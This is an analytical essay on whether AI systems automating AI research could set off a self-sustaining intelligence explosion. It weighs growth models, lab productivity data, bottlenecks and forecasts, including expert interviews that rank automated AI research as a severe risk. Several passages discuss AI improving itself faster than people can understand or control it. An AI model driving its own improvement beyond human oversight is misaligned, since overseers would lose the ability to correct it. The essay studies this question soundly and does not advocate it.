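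Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models gave a better suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

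OpenAI's figures are consistent with growing use. In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures the computing power used and doesn't show how much research it produced. OpenAI's September data do measure results, and show that 86 per cent of research tasks under 15 minutes succeeded without help. Errors accumulate over longer projects. If a five-hour project consisted of 20 such tasks, each with an independent 86 per cent chance of success, and nobody corrected any mistakes, the whole project would succeed about 5 per cent of the time.

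It is less clear how much research AI already does with no human involvement. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 26 per cent for Anthropic, while the technology writer Ramez Naam reads one of the company's graphs as showing none. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives no such percentage, but it describes agents completing substantial work alone, including over 800 fixes to a class of software errors in April 2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time in May, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

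The disagreement is probably about what counts as research. If running an experiment that somebody else specified counts, then AI does some research alone, and zero is too low. If research means deciding what to study and making the main advances, Naam is closer to the truth. Anthropic staff told METR in the autumn that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

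### From faster researchers to faster progress

A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 55 per cent of the week, making the engineer 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as productive. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

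AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and making researchers more productive doesn't give them more chips. The estimate of r from OpenAI's spending used a split of two thirds computing and one third researchers' work. As a rough illustration, with that split and a fixed amount of computing, total research input grows as the cube root of researchers' work. A fourfold gain in what researchers produce would then raise the total only 1.6-fold, and a twelvefold gain would raise it 2.3-fold. The 2.3-fold figure is close to METR's overall estimate, but that may be luck, since METR has little trust in the twelvefold figure.

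Some of the extra work is also less valuable than the work people were already doing. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and to clean up old problems they would otherwise have left alone. This raises output per person, but it may not make the next model arrive much sooner.

An even stronger claim is that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. Those inputs are still growing quickly. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR's finding that computing power did not grow *faster* helps explain why Anthropic sped up, but it does not show what would happen if the growth stopped.

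### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to this point. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research, which is roughly the ratio r from the growth equation. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1.
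2. The gain in capability from better software. Across past models, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency goes with a rise of about 0.065 points on the capability index, which makes this quantity 6.5 in their units.
3. The gain in research effort from more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

Given the first two numbers, the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

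This is the same tipping point as in the toy model with research papers. When software efficiency doubles, the index rises by about 4.5 points. At the threshold, that rise is just enough to double the research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. They then spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026 over the 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8, which works out to a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. This is well below 15 per cent, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. At 9 per cent, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so progress would slow without more staff or chips.

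Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only the work that people do. If that work accounts for a third of research input, as in the earlier illustration, the gain falls from 9 per cent per point to about 3 per cent.

But other parts of the calculation could be too pessimistic. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all stages. Using it doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their own estimate of 9 per cent. However, OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The table shows the threshold under different assumptions. The ninefold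 growth in effort is only an illustration.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point | Is 9 per cent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | Yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 31% | No |

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback was getting stronger. They do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

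METR published its assessment seven weeks later. Its finding that the pace had doubled makes a stronger loop more likely, but the figure can't be used directly in the calculation. It measures how fast Anthropic's models improved while the company's computing power was also growing, whereas the calculation requires the extra research effort that each point brings. The staff polls come closer to measuring that. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October, which would be above the 15 per cent threshold if the two models were fewer than 4.5 points apart. But using this result would mean relying on the polls that METR trusts least, and treating a gain in people's own work as a gain in all of research.

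Even crossing the threshold might produce only a brief acceleration. AI will probably speed up some parts of model-building much more than others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, further research can at most double that efficiency.

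## Why the growth might fade: diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Hardly anyone expects AI progress to accelerate forever. People disagree about whether the acceleration would end early, perhaps after doubling or tripling the pace of research, or only once AI had far surpassed human ability. Critics say that before AI gets that far, research might run short of good ideas, computing power for experiments, training data, or tasks that AI can do without people.

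### Ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most of the models, also helped measure how quickly research gets harder. He, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in a range of industries and found diminishing returns throughout. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, describes their best-known case, Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but sustaining it eventually took 18 times as much research input as in 1971.

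The same figures can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same period, which ended around 2014. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of output, which makes r, the returns to research effort, nearly 5 for chips. If chips had been able to do all the work of designing and making better chips, the standard model would have predicted explosive growth in the chip industry, even though economists use that industry to illustrate diminishing returns.

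In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes a 2010 argument by Ramez Naam about the chip maker Intel. Intel's engineers designed new processors on computers that ran on its latest ones, which created a direct feedback loop, but the company's growth still slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. The Intel case is good evidence that a feedback loop does not always lead to runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because Intel still needed people and factories for most of the work, and faster chips did not supply more of either.

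Thorstad also uses diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He points out that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. How much this matters depends partly on how performance is measured, since a linear gain in chess rating corresponds to an exponential gain in the odds of winning. It also depends on how strong the hypothesis is. Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until it causes a break in human history. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to such critics co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, states a weaker hypothesis, that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This weaker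 hypothesis could be true even if Thorstad is right about the stronger one.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each further unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics suspect something similar at Anthropic, noting that the company's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

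METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which is some evidence against spending as a cause. But spending could still be a cause, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. The growth models also already include rising costs per unit of progress. Those rising costs show that β is above zero, but the case for an explosion depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

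### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but thinks that even then, each step from more AI activity to better AI would lose too much to diminishing returns.

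A key figure in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A rough calculation, much simpler than a full model of the loop, shows how figures like these could produce a gap of the size he estimates. If experiments grow as a fixed power of token use, the exponent is log 1.6 divided by log 124, or about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments takes more than a thousand times as many tokens. If every other step in the loop just broke even, this step would leave the loop at about a tenth of the strength it needed.

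The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues also falls within Naam's range if people's work is only a third of research input. Their figures left the loop too weak by a factor of less than two, but under this assumption it is about five times too weak. Much of the gap between Naam and more hopeful modellers therefore depends on how much research as a whole speeds up when researchers work faster.

Token use is a poor measure of research labour, however. Many of the extra tokens may have gone to low-value work, and researchers may have run larger or better-chosen experiments as well as more of them. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available, so the 1.6-fold figure may partly reflect a shortage of computing power rather than a shortage of ideas.

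The loop's strength can also change. Naam's estimate covers AI systems up to the summer of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported large further gains by October, but they did so in polls that METR puts little trust in. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Separately, he considers running many copies of an AI system at once. Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest to him that extra agents help people get through many problems faster, but do much less to help the team solve harder problems. In the clearest evidence he found on larger teams, the gains were logarithmic or worse, so each doubling of the team added at most the same fixed amount.

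In the toy model of AI systems writing research papers, each doubling of software efficiency took 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but progress still accelerated because twice as many systems wrote twice as many papers. Progress would accelerate only briefly and then fade if doubling the number of systems instead added just one paper a month, so that one system wrote one, two wrote two, four wrote three and eight wrote four. The first doubling would still take two months, and the next two would take a month and a half each. But the fourth would take 1.7 months, the fifth 2.0 and the sixth 2.5, and each later one would take longer than the one before.

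A post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton University technology policy centre, uses the same idea against Good. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post gives chess as an example of a task with such diminishing returns and describes it as plausible that designing machines is similar, though it acknowledges that nobody can be sure.

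*Lossy self-improvement* argues that as companies put more computing power and more agents onto a task, more of the work is repetition, and each new part makes the system harder to improve. The post calls this a "complexity brake", a term from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

These arguments are strongest against the idea that sheer numbers of AI agents would be enough. They apply less to a loop in which each generation of AI is also more capable than the last. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, used about 10,000 agents at once during an 88-hour run. Naam points out that this figure alone doesn't show what the last 9,000 contributed. Without runs that use fewer or weaker agents, it is hard to tell whether the result depended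 more on the number of agents or the quality of the model.

### Experiments need computing power

If a company gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experimental results. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. A common formula for research output R, with researchers' work L and computing power C given equal weight, is:

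R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × C). The table shows what happens if L and C both start at 1 and researchers' work then grows while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers' work | Output with unlimited researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times |

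To find out which case AI research resembles, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed from 2014 to 2024. Counting computing power in the ordinary way gives a σ well above 1, which would allow an explosion. Counting instead how many experiments a laboratory could run at a size tied to its largest models gives a σ close to zero, which would prevent one.

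The results differ because the largest training runs grew so much over the decade. If a laboratory has 100 times as much computing power but its largest model also takes 100 times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Measured in full-size experiments, the large rise in computing power per researcher, which looked like chips replacing people, mostly disappears.

The bottleneck therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a company that could learn this only from full-size tests would need more computing power with every generation. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could improve these methods. They consider the evidence mixed, as one would expect with only four companies and ten years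 of data.

Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same computing power produces four times as many improvements. But even if perfect judgement made every experiment succeed, the gain would be only 20-fold, unless the experiments also needed less computing power or the improvements became larger.

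### Data and feedback are scarce outside mathematics and code

Models can practise mathematics and coding with little human help, because a computer can check their answers. Naam expects superhuman AI in areas like these, and thinks it already exists in games and the most formal parts of mathematics. Someone learning to run a company, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the answer may be unclear.

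Internet text, the older source of data, is also running short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 its supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts are limited too, because people may struggle to show how to do something better than any person can.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* applies a version of this objection to AI research itself. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of what AI researchers and engineers know isn't written down, including how to judge which experiments are worth running and how to keep a vast cluster of computers working. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt at using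 it would fail. He thinks delays like this could stretch an intelligence explosion over several extra years.

Companies that produce training data already report shortages of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI models. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and only a limited number are available to hire.

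Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does, so better learning methods must be possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving car company Waymo needed. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such methods fairly quickly, and an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up law or medicine from a small number of examples. The driving comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since a 17-year-old already has 17 years of experience with roads, objects and other people, but it does show that people can learn to drive without millions of practice drives.

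Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at work like inventing a new way of learning. If he is right, AI might become superhuman at improving code and test scores long before it could manage a company or a laboratory. But if Davidson is right, the data shortage would delay the explosion and then largely disappear. The companies are spending billions of dollars a year on outside data, which suggests that they take the problem seriously and expect money to help.

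### A few slow tasks can hold back the rest

Amdahl's law, which already limits how much Anthropic gains from faster coding, applies to whole research projects too. Suppose the steps of a project happen in sequence, and steps that take up 10 per cent of the time today cannot go any faster. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the whole project speeds up 9.2-fold. Even if the rest took no time, the speed-up would be only tenfold.

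The tenfold limit assumes that a laboratory cannot compensate for the slow tasks. In practice, it could move people from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and partly make up for a weak result in one area with a stronger result in another. Tadepalli's model allows for both. If people must still do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ here measures how well one task can stand in for another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is zero, and a 10 per cent share gives the same tenfold limit. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370.

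The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. With σ at 0.61, each halving of the human share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the work, but an explosion can happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model that includes hardware research. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

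OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers early hints of such bottlenecks. The company's agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. So a laboratory could automate the monitoring almost completely and still have to wait for people to write that code.

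Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate how close automation is. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 to 35 months at METR's rate of one doubling every four to seven months. But he also finds that OpenAI's real-world task length grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026.

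The results look more hopeful by a different standard of success. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, twice the share in March. If researchers can quickly tell good results from bad ones, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because they can run it several times and keep the best attempt. But if checking takes as long as doing the work, even an 80 per cent success rate may not be enough.

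### Some steps have to wait for others

Adding researchers does not shorten a three-month training run, and some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a new generation of AI takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, a speedup of less than two times. Ord has shown that any minimum cycle length rules out infinite growth, but these delays become a practical problem much earlier.

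More efficient training could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep improving one model with further training after the long first stage, instead of starting again each time. They say they have no direct evidence on how far either approach could go. Companies have so far tended to use efficiency gains to make more capable models, but a company in a hurry could use them to shorten its runs instead.

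### The older dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Most of these arguments were made long before AI could do any research. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. Their collected posts open with Hanson's thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to build tools that will build better tools. Hanson compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who also set out to make better tools for making tools. Engelbart's ideas changed computing, but his group did not outgrow the rest of the economy, because most progress came from elsewhere. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many contributors each adding a little and learning from the others.

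Yudkowsky thought that an AI system could use its gains directly to improve its own ability to think, whereas farming, science and computers had made people more productive without giving them larger or faster brains. He therefore considered better tools the wrong comparison for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central question the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI system gets from using its improved abilities on itself.

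He compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the key number, k, is how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If k is below 1 for AI, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, as he took Hanson to believe, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and the gains come back quickly, one system may race ahead.

The speed of the feedback matters as well as its strength. In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, k (the average number of further fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to shut it down safely after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons were delayed. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Long training runs might similarly slow an intelligence explosion and give people time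 to react.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly without evolution taking ten times as long over each new step, so he saw no sign that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. He called his own short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Its obvious weakness is that natural selection changes genes by trial and error over many generations, while an AI laboratory uses up known ideas and needs expensive experiments. The difficulty of one may therefore be weak evidence about the difficulty of the other.

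The record since then doesn't settle the matter. AI companies have depended on chips, money and data from the whole economy, and several of them have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would have expected. But general-purpose systems now help to improve their own successors inside a few companies, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described. Hanson also expected growth to speed up greatly. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which the world economy would double in between a month and a year.

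### Faster for a while or faster for good

Very few critics still deny that AI progress has accelerated. El Louadi (2025) did so in November 2025 in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that progress had been smooth and that returns to spending were falling. His figures show yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. Measurements from 2026 have since made his claim of no acceleration out of date. His claim that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement without human help has held up much better.

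Some evidence suggests that the acceleration is uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected historical records for seven optimisation problems, including compressing text, playing chess and training a small language model quickly, and found no clear acceleration up to August. This deserves some weight because making things run faster is a large part of AI research. Solutions to the mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős did seem to be arriving faster, although METR found it hard to say what the normal rate had been.

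Most of the other objections accept that progress could speed up and dispute what would happen next. Forethought treats these as separate questions. In its account, fully automated research would go much faster than today's because many more researchers would be working, and progress would then either keep accelerating or slow down again. Naam's estimate, the fading toy model and Tadepalli's definition of an explosion concern only the second question, whether the acceleration would last. Tadepalli's definition requires a lasting rise in the growth rate, so the 51 per cent of his simulations without an explosion can include temporary acceleration. Naam expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology has.

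The computing objection could be more serious. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, as in the last row of the table, even the initial jump would be small, because a million new researchers would at most double the output. If they are substitutes, the objection hardly matters. Slow tasks and long training runs would limit how fast each generation of AI arrives, while a shortage of data would mainly limit how many kinds of work it could master.

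A limit on the pace of AI research does not limit how capable AI can eventually become. A laboratory that could never work more than ten times as fast as today could still reach any level of capability that slower research would have reached, only sooner. Capability would stop rising only if researchers ran out of improvements to find, and knowing that ideas get harder to find is not enough to work out at what level that would happen.

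## What forecasters and AI researchers expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

The growth models don't settle the main question, because nobody has measured the returns to research effort well enough to know whether they are above or below 1. Forecasters can still give probabilities, and they can draw on evidence that doesn't fit into a single equation, such as how often past bottlenecks persisted. Their forecasts add no new evidence about the mechanism, but anyone can check them once the date has passed, unless an event such as human extinction has left nobody to do so.

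### Three separate questions

People who give an "AI timeline" often merge three questions: when AI will be able to do AI research without human help, how fast progress will be after that, and how likely a catastrophe is. An early date for automated research does not answer the other two. Research could become fully automated in 2028 and speed up for only a few months, and even a long acceleration could end without a catastrophe.

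In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking separately about the arrival of human-level AI and the transition from there to superintelligence. The experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within 30 years. Someone can agree with that without expecting an intelligence explosion, since a 25-year transition would be far too slow to count as one.

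A forecaster can also estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive without predicting how fast AI will improve itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, defining AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The author thinks nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go. It could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or it could "go vertical".

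Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. That habit would fit the 2047 date but not the 2061 date, which was more than 40 years away at the time.

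### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the most detailed study of what researchers think about automated AI research, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

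Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse. Seventeen feared that AI development would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to the correction premise.

The paper does not count how many interviewees expected an intelligence explosion. Nearly all accepted that AI could improve itself (the paper mentions two clear dissenters in one place and one in another), but 16 of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 people called automated research a severe risk, at least 11 of them must also have raised such doubts. For them, the danger does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

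The interviewers' definition may have made the answers less clear. It has each generation of AI building the next one "faster and better than the last time", which sounds like acceleration, but describes the result as exponential growth. In the standard model, exponential growth is the borderline case where r is exactly 1.

The clearest split was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, and academics, who more often expected large obstacles. One PhD student doubited that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance. A researcher with experience at a leading company replied, in effect, that insiders had seen many such objections fail over the years. Academics described colleagues who would treat anyone raising the subject as a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out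 that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

Participants also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response. Almost all favoured more transparency, and many expected to need it. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep AI systems capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

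Field and colleagues recruited seven people because they had published on the subject, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which also funded the study. Agreement among 20 of the 25 participants therefore does not show that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree. The smaller counts are also rough. One author developed the categories alone and used Claude to sort some of the answers, and in the abstract the number of participants who expected systems of this kind to stay increasingly in-house is 17, not ten.

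### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events over months or a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to forecast the risks and try to persuade each other.

The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. According to the Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

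Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on these overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but both found AI harder to forecast. The wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances in AI that then happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. This comparison shows that both groups found the pace surprising, but it leaves out advances that did not happen, so someone who gave high probabilities to everything would look accurate.

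The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that surveys the same experts and superforecasters repeatedly, so a shift in the results is more likely to reflect people changing their minds. The panel covers the three questions in separate rounds. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers how automation would affect AI development, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

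*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Results like these depend heavily on wording. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel's first results, because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' judgements.

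### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments these leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

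Todd included his own forecasts, most of which he had made as a member of the institute's panel in August 2025.

| Measure | His forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
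| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

His forecasts for the two test scores were far too low, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. He had not expected AI to pass 94 per cent on FrontierMath until about 2030. His task-length forecast seems on course, and his revenue forecast may prove too high. Superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that level by July.

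AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics missed by decades. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

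Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether it would stay fast, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so a similar advance later may take a score from 10 to 20 per cent rather than to 12.

Many other forecasters probably misjudged the 2024 trend in the same way. If so, the misses on mathematics, programming and task length mostly reflect one mistake, and people should learn less from them than from three independent mistakes.

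Forecasters did not all err in the same direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He later argued that this had come true inside Anthropic, but thezvi (2026) judged the prediction clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic output and employment by now.

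### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the plot as an intelligence explosion that passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

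Not everyone who wrote AI 2027 expected its events to happen on schedule. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but he thought a later date was more likely than not. Journalists often missed the difference and treated every later estimate as a retreat.

Their estimates have still moved a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

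METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 per cent. He and his co-authors all now think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system able to take over AI research, will arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. One co-author, Eli Lifland, previously had a median date of around 2030. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

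Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the original scenario's pace, but the authors calculate that, if METR is right, the part of progress that comes from AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario. The second comparison matters more for the feedback loop, but it rests on METR's rough estimate. The authors also call METR's report their biggest single reason for the revision, so if METR was wrong, much of the revision was too.

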